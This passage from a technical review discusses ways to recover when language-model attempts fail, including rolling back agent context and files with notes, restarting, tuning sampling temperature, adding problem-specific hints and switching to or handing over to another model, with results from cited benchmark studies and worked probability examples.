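Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed in this way and made two identical copies of each run's context and files. An agent that could only continue recovered in 8% of cases, and an agent that could also roll back recovered in 30%. Both agents received a record of the failure and were asked not to repeat it, so this advice alone doesn't explain the difference. But neither had a step limit, so the agent with rollback may also have done more work.

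They then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4 on all 82 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full rollback: context, files and notes | 87.8% |
| Context not rolled back | 65.9% |
| No notes | 51.2% |
| Files not rolled back | 43.9% |
| No rollback at all (continuing) | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rolling back. When the system restored the context but not the files, the agent's history no longer matched the files. Clearing the context can therefore do harm if the environment still contains the results of the discarded steps.

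The low score without notes probably has a different cause. These runs used greedy decoding, so an agent that returns to a checkpoint without a note usually chooses the same action again. With sampling, a rollback without notes would work like a new attempt from partway through the task, so notes would probably matter less.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of notes with a similar system, in which a reviewer decides when to roll back. On the simulated laboratory tasks of ScienceWorld, withholding the notes from the agent lowered success from 76.8% to 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 79.7% to 74.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. The reviewer still had the notes, so this test may understate their value.

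### Starting over with notes

A restart removes every trace of the failed attempt from the files, but it also removes any work that was correct. Zhuang and colleagues compared it with continuing and with rollback on MettleBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
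| Continuing | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restarting with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rollback with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rollback did best on both benchmarks. Restarting with notes did better than continuing on MettleBench but worse on Terminal-Bench. The differences on Terminal-Bench are small in absolute terms, since restarting solved seven fewer tasks than continuing and rollback solved four more than continuing.

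One MettleBench task shows how a restart can do worse than a rollback. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the code that reads FITS image files in Astropy, an astronomy library. It also had to build a catalogue of image files and leave six deliberately damaged ones unchanged.

The agent that could only continue from its current state repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. The restarting agent got the original files back each time but lost its repairs. It restarted 26 times, failed in various ways and ended up meeting 8 requirements.

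The agent with rollback made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It returned to the point just before it ran the program, which kept its earlier repairs and restored the files the program had damaged. It had a note warning about the wrong mode, and on the second try it met all 10 requirements.

Some of rollback's advantage may come from better notes. A program compiled the restart notes from the test results, including which requirement had failed and how often. The agents wrote their own rollback notes, which could rule out an explanation or suggest a new plan.

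Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the reviewer and the method of writing notes the same:

| Variant on ScienceWorld | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Notes and a restart | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Notes and rollback to a chosen checkpoint | 36.7% | 79.7% |

For the stronger model, restarting did worse than continuing with notes. The weaker model's results differ too little to rank the three methods with confidence.

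Notes can help a restart even if they don't describe the particular failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by writing Python programs, allowing up to six attempts in each of 700 scenes. Plain resampling solved 73.1% of the scenes. Adding compiled guidance to the retries raised this to 89.6%, and adding a fixed template for the task raised it to 90.1%.

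The first attempt succeeded in 19.3% of scenes. Six independent attempts at that rate would solve 72%, which is about what plain resampling achieved. The results with either kind of guidance are consistent with each retry succeeding about 34% of the time. A version that included guidance from the beginning succeeded on 36.9% of first attempts and solved 92.4% of scenes within six, although its prompt also differed in other ways. If the useful advice is known in advance, there is no reason to wait for a failure before giving it.

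### Notes that rebuild the failure

Notes can also preserve the mistake the rollback was supposed to remove. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. It picked up a hand towel first. The agent can hold only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up produced "Nothing happens."

The reviewer blamed the sink and the other objects instead of the agent's full hand. Early rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel, and the notes eventually listed the correct cloth as unusable. The fourth rollback returned to the start, when the agent's hand was empty, but the agent immediately took the towel again and repeated the failure. It rolled back nine times before running out of steps.

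The notes steered the agent away from the cloth, but they may not explain why it reached for the towel. It had also reached for the towel on its first attempt, before it had any notes, so it might have done so again after a restart with nothing carried over.

The system's instructions for describing a failure partly address this problem. They require each cause to include the condition under which the action failed, because the agent may read "X does not work" as a ban on X in its next attempt. The notes about the cloth didn't mention that the agent's hand was full, which was the condition that mattered.

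In another failed run, the notes were plausible but didn't lead the agent to try anything new. The agent had to make red paper, and it read a recipe that said to mix paper and red paint. In its notes, it kept suggesting that it hadn't found the right name or method for handling the paper. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 commands with varied wording, but never used the command "mix".

Rollback can also succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. One agent had to move a battery to a box in the bedroom but had left the battery in the workshop. When the agent tried to pick up the battery while in the bedroom, the command failed, and the notes listed the command's wording as the cause. The rollback happened to return the agent to the workshop, where the same command worked.

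Yu and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate what can happen, and they allowed extra steps so that the repeated rollbacks would be visible. The cases don't show how often this happens.

### Choosing when and where to go back

Yu and colleagues try to return to the latest checkpoint that is free of the cause of the failure, so that no more good work is discarded than necessary. Their system first narrows the search to a stretch of the run, then compares the checkpoints within it. With Qwen3.8-27B, this method solved 79.7% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 72.0% when the model chose a checkpoint in one step. With Qwen3-14B, the two methods were almost equal.

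The exact point an agent rolls back to may matter less than keeping some of its work. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) had the agent EvoCUA-32B retry OSWorld desktop tasks it had failed, up to five times, from different starting points: the beginning, the step just before the error, a random earlier step and a step chosen by a language model. All three intermediate points, even the random one, worked better than a full reset. The advantage was largest with few retries and shrank with more, because full resets also got more chances to succeed.

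Bang and colleagues sampled the agent's actions at temperature 0.7, so returning to the same point could lead to a different result. They restored each point by replaying the recorded actions and excluded cases where the replay failed, so their results show what an accurate rollback can achieve but not how easy it is to perform one.

The timing is harder to get right, because agents seldom stop by themselves when a run has gone wrong. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), 82% of failed recoveries by coding agents continued without making real progress. A developer might add a monitor that predicts failure and triggers a restart, but even if the prediction is accurate, the new attempt may fail too.

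Suppose that half of all runs would fail, that the monitor is right about 90% of both the failing and the successful runs, and that a restarted run succeeds with probability R. The monitor restarts 45% of all runs correctly, which gains 45R percentage points. It also restarts 5% that would have succeeded, which loses 5(1 − R) points. The overall change is

45R − 5(1 − R) = 50R − 5

The monitor lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarted runs never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time (R = 0.8). Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90%.

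Restarting a run is better when a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. A run may look bad because the task is hard, in which case a fresh attempt would go badly too. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) notes that measurements of an agent's run depend strongly on the software issue the agent is working on, so warning signs may reflect the issue more than the attempt.

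In tests on 19 SymPy issues, Jain and Vedam found that restarting raised one model's success rate by 2.3 points and lowered another's by 42.3. The gain came from a single failed run and didn't recur on new tasks.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how much restarting at the right point could help. Restarting failed runs at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, assuming the method never restarted a run that was going to succeed. Four language models were also tested for locating the error, and restarting where any one of them placed it lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points. These models often flagged failing runs late or not at all, and the newest ones also flagged most of the successful runs they checked.

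### What a rollback can't undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It does not undo network requests, calls to external services or changes in programs outside the folder. Its snapshots of the folder also leave out empty directories, most file permissions and, in some cases, the history of a code repository.

A rollback can't retract a sent email either, as Yu and colleagues point out. It also removes the record of the email from the context, so the agent could send it again. The notes therefore need to list any outside actions that have already taken effect.

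On a live website or a company's own system, there may be no way to save a checkpoint, so the agent would have to undo its mistakes itself. Bang and colleagues pushed agents off course and checked whether they could return to the earlier state. To catch changes that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as an altered settings file, they replayed the rest of a successful run from the restored state and checked whether it still completed the task.

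Without instructions to go back, even the strongest agents rarely did so, and EvoCUA-32B went back successfully less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions raised the recovery rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across agents, but overall task success changed only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs per setting, neither change is clearly larger than chance variation.

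An imperfect undo can also mislead the agent. In one run, a terminal window covered the font menu after the attempted recovery, but the agent tried to scroll through the menu as if it were still open.

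## Changing the temperature or the prompt

Clearing a failed attempt from the context returns the model to the original prompt's success rate. If that rate is very low, fresh retries won't help much, and the user has to change the probabilities that the model draws from. The two easiest ways are to change the temperature or the prompt.

### What temperature does across a whole answer

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are useful or harmful. Suppose a model takes the right approach to a problem 1% of the time, and each of the answer's 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins it. The success rate is 1% × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37%. Now suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of the right approach to 9% and the chance of a fatal error to 0.3% per token. The success rate is then 9% × 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.45%. Although the right approach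 is nine times as likely, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success only falls from about 810 to about 670.

The effect depends heavily on the length of the answer:

| Length of answer | Success rate at the lower temperature | Success rate at the higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37% | 0.45% |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.14% | 0.02% |

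With these numbers, the higher temperature does harm once the answer is longer than about 1,100 tokens.

The assumed error rates also favor the higher temperature. If the approach depends on a choice between two tokens, going from 1% to 9% requires doubling the temperature. By the same softmax formula, this would raise a 0.1% risk at every token to about 3%, and almost every answer of 1,000 tokens would contain a fatal error. An increase to only 0.3% is realistic if the risk is concentrated in a few uncertain tokens. For example, if one token in 100 has a 10% chance of being a fatal error, doubling the temperature raises that chance to 25%, and the average over all tokens from 0.1% to 0.25%.

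One way to avoid this trade-off is to raise the temperature only while the model chooses its approach. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that samples a plan at temperature 1.2, then uses a second call to turn it into a full answer at the default temperature. In the example above, a 9% chance of the right plan combined with the original error rate would give a success rate of 3.3%.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success rates change with temperature in four open models. They used coding problems, mathematics problems and questions about what characters in a story believe, and typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, and the success rate fell as the temperature moved away from it. For questions that greedy decoding got right, the best temperature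 was 0. For the others, the success rate was zero at temperature 0, rose to a peak as the temperature increased, and then declined.

The model's success rate peaked just above temperature 0 on many of the easier questions it had failed at 0. A little randomness was enough to get it away from its wrong first choice, so when an answer fails at temperature 0, a small increase is worth trying before a large one.

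### Spreading attempts over several temperatures

Trying several temperatures seems sensible if the best one differs by problem and isn't known in advance. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this with four small Qwen3 models. They drew 1,024 samples per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at temperature 0. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% at temperature 0.6 and 73.3% with all the temperatures combined. The average gain from combining temperatures, across the four models and five benchmarks, was 7.3 points.

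In these comparisons, the single temperature had 1,024 samples per problem and the combination had about 12,300. Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, with 13,312 samples at temperature 0.7. The combination scored 6.7 points higher than that, or two more problems out of 30.

After the researchers excluded correct answers with invalid reasoning, the extra samples at temperature 0.7 solved no problems that the first 1,024 hadn't. Temperature 0.7 alone must therefore have solved two more problems than temperature 0.6 with the same number of samples. So half of the 13.3 points came from comparing the combination of temperatures with 0.6 alone instead of 0.7 alone.

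Wu and colleagues argue that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. In their example, the model had to count the zeros of a trigonometric function, and it succeeded in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. But even if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no success at 0.9. Testing many temperatures on several hard problems will produce some gaps like this by chance.

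Splitting the attempts also has a drawback, because each problem gets fewer attempts at the temperature that suits it. Suppose there are two kinds of problem, each with a 2% success rate at its own best temperature and almost none at the other's. If 100 attempts are split evenly between the two temperatures, each problem has about a 64% chance of being solved. If all 100 attempts use a temperature in between, that chance is 78% when the success rate there is 1.5% for both kinds, and 39% when it is 0.5%. Orly and colleagues prove that when success rates are low, splitting solves more problems only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the intermediate one.

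Most of the problems they tested had enough overlap for a compromise temperature to work well. They calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each number of attempts. This mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Its advantage was much smaller when they also chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly across temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did, was slightly worse than using a well-chosen single temperature. It is still a reasonable choice for a developer who has no data for tuning, because some of the attempts will be at a suitable temperature.

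### Why the best temperature can depend on the number of attempts

For a single problem, the temperature with the highest success rate per attempt is best however many attempts the user makes, because a higher success rate always raises the chance of at least one success. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) uses this fact to explain the common finding that the best temperature for a whole benchmark rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI's 2021 study of its coding model Codex, for example, found that a temperature of about 0.2 worked best for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

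The best temperature for a benchmark can depend on the number of attempts, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy, and the model's success rate on them falls from 60% at temperature 0 to 30% at temperature 1. The other half are hard, and its success rate on them rises from 25% to 40%. With one attempt per problem, temperature 0 is best, because raising it loses more on the easy problems than it gains on the hard ones. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy problems either way, so the hard ones matter more. The best temperature is then 0.67, at which the model solves 99.0% of the problems, compared with 97.2% at temperature 0.

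Not every failed prompt needs a higher temperature. Repeated failures suggest that a problem is hard for the model, but that justifies raising the temperature only if hard problems generally do better at higher temperatures. Jeong constructs another example in which the best temperature falls as the number of attempts grows. Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning.

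A developer who runs many problems can choose a temperature without knowing how hard each problem is. Orly and colleagues show that the choice matters most for problems that take about as many attempts as the developer can make. It matters little for much easier problems, which the model solves at almost any reasonable temperature, or for much harder ones, which it fails regardless. When the researchers deliberately distorted the mix of difficulties in their tuning data, the chosen temperatures usually still worked well on the original mix.

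### When the goal is a correct vote

These results all assume that the user can recognize a correct answer. A user who can't, and relies on a majority vote instead, may gain nothing from a higher temperature. Suppose the answer depends on a choice between two tokens, and the correct one has a probability of 10%. Doubling the temperature raises that to 25%. With eleven attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 69% to 96%, but the chance that the correct answer wins the vote rises only from 0.03% to 3%.

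Temperature can't change which of two tokens is more likely at a given step, but it can change which final answer is most common, because a long answer involves many choices and different chains of thought can reach the same answer. Changing the temperature helps a vote among sampled answers only if the correct answer becomes more common relative to its strongest competitor.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports tests of this kind from AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made up to eight attempts at each problem, and the software took a weighted vote. The standard setup used temperature 1.0 and the same prompt for every attempt. Nitarach varied the temperature or gave some attempts a different strategy: starting with small cases, working backwards, or classifying the problem first.

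| Setup | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Standard (21 runs) | 39.3 on average, ranging from 34 to 42 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Temperature 1.2, with the least likely tokens discarded | 37 |
| Five standard prompts and three others | 40 |
| Three standard prompts and five others | 40 |
| Two standard prompts and six others | 38 |
| All eight prompts asking for code first (three runs) | 41, 38, 34 |

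No change produced a large improvement in Nitarach's experiments. The prompt that asked for code first looked promising when it scored 41, but two repeats brought its average down to 37.7. The results are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusions that temperature 1.0 is optimal and that more varied prompts lower the score. Identical runs of the standard setup differed by up to eight problems, and every score in the table lies within that range. The one run at temperature 0.8 beat the average at 1.0.

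Nitarach argues that attempts at temperature 1.0 already make uncorrelated errors, so varying the prompt adds nothing. The evidence is a correlation, computed separately for each problem, that was always negative. But the formula estimates the success rate from the same votes it tests, so with N attempts it always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, whatever the model answered. The calculation is therefore not evidence that fresh attempts are independent, although they are.

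Varied prompts could still help a vote by making the correct answer more common than the leading wrong one. The alternative strategies probably didn't do that here. When Nitarach used each of them for all eight attempts, they scored 37, 39 and 36.

The competition's hosts estimated that the same model solves about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once when given 20 attempts at each, and about 49 when given 100. A good verifier would therefore have helped more than any of the changes in the table.

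### When a scoring model picks the answer

A scoring model can also choose among the attempts. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the scores to adjust the sampling as well. The software makes half the attempts at temperature 0.8, scores them, and selects the best quarter of them. It then uses those answers to fit a temperature and a shift in the logits that favours the kinds of tokens they contain. The model makes the remaining attempts with these settings, and the scoring model chooses the final answer from both halves.

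The fitted temperature was higher for harder problems and for larger numbers of attempts. The software picks the temperature that makes the high-scoring answers most probable. Those answers were more varied on hard problems, so a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution, fitted them better. This doesn't show that the model solves more problems at a higher temperature.

Changing the temperature alone brought no consistent gain. With 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 50.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 76.8% to 76.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Adding the shift in the logits raised these to 51.8% and 77.8%. Tang and colleagues also tried fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 on the Llama model, with up to 64 attempts. Lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy, but at very low temperatures additional attempts helped little.

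Many users can't change the temperature, so they can only change the prompt. Chat apps seldom have a temperature control, and some current models don't support the setting through their APIs either.

### Suggesting a different approach

A new prompt can do something that temperature can't, which is to make a previously unlikely token the most likely one. How much it helps depends on what the prompt adds. Labiad and colleagues compared several kinds of hint on the two sets of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times in a row. Each method had 128 new attempts per problem. The ones with hints split their attempts over about ten hints per problem:

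| Hints in the prompt | Solved, first set | Solved, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| General advice, the same for every problem | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Specific to the problem, from an untrained 7B model | 28.9% | 15.0% |
| Specific to the problem, from an untrained 32B model | 33.8% | 15.3% |
| Specific to the problem, from a trained 7B model | 39.2% | 18.6% |

The general advice included "Try a different angle than the obvious one", which is close to what a frustrated user might type. The advice helped slightly on the first set and not at all on the second. Hints written for a different problem worked about as well, with 23.9% of the first set solved. So most of the benefit came from suggesting an approach that suited the problem, not from changing the wording.

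To train the hint writer, Labiad and colleagues had it produce eight lists of hints for each problem. The 32B model then made 128 attempts with each list, and the reward for a list was the success rate of its best hint. Training takes 1,024 answers per problem at every step, but once the hint writer is trained, writing the hints adds less than 0.3% to the computation for 128 attempts. The same hint writer also raised Llama-3.3-70B from 26.2% to 34.3% on the first set, although it had not been trained with that model.

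Using several different hints mattered as much as their quality. The 32B model solved 22.7% of the first set when all 128 attempts used one randomly chosen hint from the trained model, and 39.8% when the attempts were spread over ten hints, although the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed.

One good hint can more than make up for nine bad ones, as long as the user can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, so 128 attempts have a 23% chance of at least one success. One of ten hints raises the success rate to 5%, and the other nine are misleading and halve it to 0.1%. If 13 attempts use the good hint and 115 use the others, the chance of at least one success rises to 54%.

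Without a verifier, this advantage mostly disappears. Even with the trained hints, a single attempt on the first set succeeded only 2.2% of the time on average, so a correct answer would rarely win a vote among attempts.

Hints also did little for problems that the model could already solve. An earlier study had reported that a method producing about one hint per problem beat plain resampling, but its baseline used temperature 0.8 and sampled each token from only the top 50% of the probability. Labiad and colleagues repeated the method on the whole MATH-500 benchmark. With temperature 1.0 and a 95% threshold for both methods, the hints slightly lowered the share of problems solved in nearly all of the 25 combinations of models. An apparent gain from a new prompt may therefore only compensate for overly restrictive sampling settings.

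### Asking for several answers at once

To counter mode collapse, a user can ask for several answers in one request. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user also asks for a probability with each answer. The version in *Gacha Decoding* has the model write a set number of responses, estimate how likely each would be, and sample them from "the full distribution".

This can work because a model asked for one metaphor will most likely give the usual one, but a model asked for five will most likely list five different ones. The model also has its earlier answers in context as it writes the list, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across fresh retries. The probabilities are generated text, though, and needn't match how often the model would give each answer.

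The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be necessary, since much of the variety seems to come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for many answers, and scored the models on how many different answers they covered. With up to 100 answers per question, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 89.3% with Llama 8B and 77.6% with GPT-4o. The paper's own prompt, which asked for all the answers without probabilities, scored 92.4% and 92.8%. Adding probabilities to that prompt raised Llama's score slightly, to 93.8%, and lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%.

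A prompt also can't fully restore the variety that training removes from a model's answers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that returns some of a chatbot's layers to their state before post-training. With the same Verbalized Sampling prompt, the restored models gave more varied answers than the unrestored ones in all three model families tested.

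## Switching to another model

Switching to another model changes the weights, which adjusting the temperature or the prompt does not. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let users switch partway through a task. Whether a switch works better than another retry depends on how much the two models' failures overlap.

### The chance that the second model succeeds

When model A fails, whether switching to model B helps depends on P(B succeeds | A has failed), which can be far below B's average success rate. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and that A and B each succeed on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so both average 50%. Out of 100 prompts, A fails on 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. On average, B then solves 4.5 of each kind, which is 9 of the 50, or 18%. A second attempt by A would also succeed 18% of the time, so switching to B in this example is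 no better than retrying A.

In general, let θ_A and θ_B be the two models' success rates on a prompt, and s_A and s_B their averages over all prompts. Then

P(B succeeds | A has failed) = s_B − Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / (1 − s_A)

The covariance is large when A and B tend to do well on the same prompts and badly on the same prompts. If we replace B with A in the formula, the covariance becomes A's variance, and the result is the chance that a retry succeeds. So if the two models have the same average success rate, switching beats a single retry only when the covariance is smaller than A's variance.

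If model B solves a larger share of prompts (s_B) than model A does (s_A), it must solve at least (s_B − s_A)/(1 − s_A) of the prompts A fails, however much their failures overlap. For example, a model that solves 80% of prompts must solve at least half of those failed by a model that solves 60%.

Even a weaker model can be worth trying after enough failures. In the earlier mixture, A succeeds 50% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest, so a retry's chance of success falls to 16.7% after one failure and 1.5% after five. If B succeeds 30% of the time on the first half and 10% on the second, switching to B succeeds 16.7% of the time after one failure by A and still 10.6% after five, because most of the remaining prompts are ones that A can't solve and B occasionally can.

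### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

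Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more often. Based on a regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share about 74% of their wrong answers. Switching between leading models from different companies may therefore change less than one might expect.

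These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often B would have been right. The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the similarity, because some wrong options are plausible enough that almost any model might choose them.

Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which covers 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6. They estimated how often other models' wrong answers to each question coincided, then scored each pair of models by how far its shared wrong answers exceeded that level. A score of 0 means no excess, and 1 is the maximum.

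To predict which pairs of models would fail differently, the researchers compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, alone and in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After an adjustment for how often each character appeared, the excess of shared errors over chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. When pairs were grouped by how much their answers differed in meaning, the excess was nearly the same (0.141 and 0.139), so a backup model whose opinions sound different won't necessarily make different mistakes. The relationship between compression similarity and shared errors was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

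### Voting among models and checking their answers

A user with several models can let them vote, or can check their answers one by one until one passes. The two methods can give very different results, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, 15 models answered 305 legal questions with four options each. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

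A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A perfect verifier would have picked those correct answers, but they were often outvoted.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is a little too strong, since the average model scored 75% and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Weighting weak and strong models equally also lowered the vote's score. But four models did better alone, so a user who knew which they were would have had no reason to hold a vote.

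The 98.4% is slightly below chance, since 15 random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 questions, and at least one of the other 14 models was right on 24 of them. Fourteen random guesses would have included the right option on 28 or 29. The other models did worse than guessing on these questions because they tended to choose the same wrong options.

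All 15 models missed the remaining five questions. One was about a government resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt, so the remedy was to supply the document.

A second model used as the verifier also shares some of the first model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the true ones. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

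### A second model or just a second attempt

Software issues are a better test of switching than multiple-choice questions, because a random guess almost never passes a test suite. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed the runs of seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The best model solved 76.8% of the issues and all seven together solved 86.8%, so the other six solved 43% of the best model's failures. Sending those failures to one fixed second model added 6.9 percentage points. That model solved about 30% of them, compared with the seven models' average of 72% on the whole benchmark.

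Researchers often take the gap between the best single model and all the models combined as evidence that models have different strengths. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), for example, reports gaps of 3.5 to 27.8 points and calls them an opportunity for combining models.

But a gap appears even when no model has a special strength. In an example from Shi and Assunção, model A solves each issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, 18 points more than A alone. If A runs twice instead, at least one run succeeds 91% of the time. Shi and Assunção also simulated models that differed only in overall ability, so their ranking was the same on every issue. The simulated gaps were about as large as the real 10-point gap.

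In repeated runs by two Llama models on 522 issues, choosing a model for each issue based on past runs on that issue gained only 0.09 points on new runs over always using the better model. The difficulty of the issue explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, chance differences between runs explained 42%, and only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a particular issue. This last figure could be higher for models from different developers, which may share fewer weaknesses than two models from the same family.

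Shi and Assunção attribute the 6.9-point gain to the extra attempt rather than the choice of model. That is plausible, but each of the seven models ran only once per issue, so we can't tell from the data how many failures a retry by the best model would have fixed. For 45% of all the failures, none of the seven models solved the issue.

### Handing over an unfinished attempt

A new model can also keep the context and continue from where the old one got stuck. Pipis and colleagues tried this with the letter problem, on which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept looping. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over just before the final loop, none of five greedy continuations looped. Only two distinct continuations appeared among the five, one that reached the correct answer and one that missed a case.

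At temperature 0.7, 34 of 50 continuations sampled from the teacher contained a useful insight, compared with one from the student. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and eight. For this prompt, switching to a better model helped far more than adding randomness. This result covers only one problem, and Pipis and colleagues didn't compare the handover with letting the teacher start from scratch. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also reports that models can often use another model's partial reasoning when they are free to continue it, depending on the task and their own ability.

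*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopRoute, a system that makes such handovers automatic and brief. Its default model, Jev, scores a list of possible actions quickly and with little compute, without writing out any reasoning. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state, the software blocks it. A larger model then reads the task and history, takes up to two actions, and returns control to Jev.

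In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The larger model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev reached the 100-step limit before finishing.

Yu, Ma and colleagues also tested two ways of breaking the loop with Jev alone. The table shows the success rate and the average cost per task, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the larger model:

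| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Finding objects with a map (MapReader) | Cooking game (TextWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6%, $0.0074 | 39.0%, $0.0059 | 54.0%, $0.0096 |
| Jev, taking its next-best action | 88.8%, $0.0062 | 62.0%, $0.0050 | 66.0%, $0.0081 |
| Jev, asked again without the repeated action | 82.8%, $0.0077 | 62.0%, $0.0072 | 66.0%, $0.0116 |
| LoopRoute | 94.8%, $0.0074 | 97.0%, $0.0083 | 83.0%, $0.0131 |
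| DeepSeek throughout | 94.0%, $0.0237 | 98.0%, $0.0118 | 92.0%, $0.0219 |

LoopRoute cost about as much as asking Jev again, and its success rate was 12 to 35 percentage points higher. On MapReader, the two methods that used only Jev cut repeated actions from 5,462 to about 40, compared with 282 for LoopRoute, but solved only 62% of tasks. Jev could avoid the repeated action but often failed to choose a useful alternative. Jev chooses each action without reasoning, so the result may not apply to retries by a model that can reason.

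The timing of the help also mattered. Yu, Ma and colleagues compared LoopRoute with calling another larger model, GLM-5.3, at random steps about as often as LoopRoute did. LoopRoute solved 99% of the MapReader tasks, compared with 74% for random calls, and 86% of the cooking games, compared with 75%. Part of this difference may come from the length of the help, because LoopRoute's takeovers lasted two actions and random calls lasted only one.

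Across seven larger models, LoopRoute averaged 98.6%, 99.1% and 84.1% on the three benchmarks and cost 31 to 71% less than using the larger model throughout. But with GPT-6-Astra, a MapReader task still cost about $0.18, 30 times as much as with Jev alone.

A loop detector brings in help only after the agent has repeated itself, which can be too late. In the cooking game, GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it was in control throughout, but LoopRoute won only 83. In all 17 lost games, Jev had taken an irreversible action, such as destroying an ingredient the recipe required.

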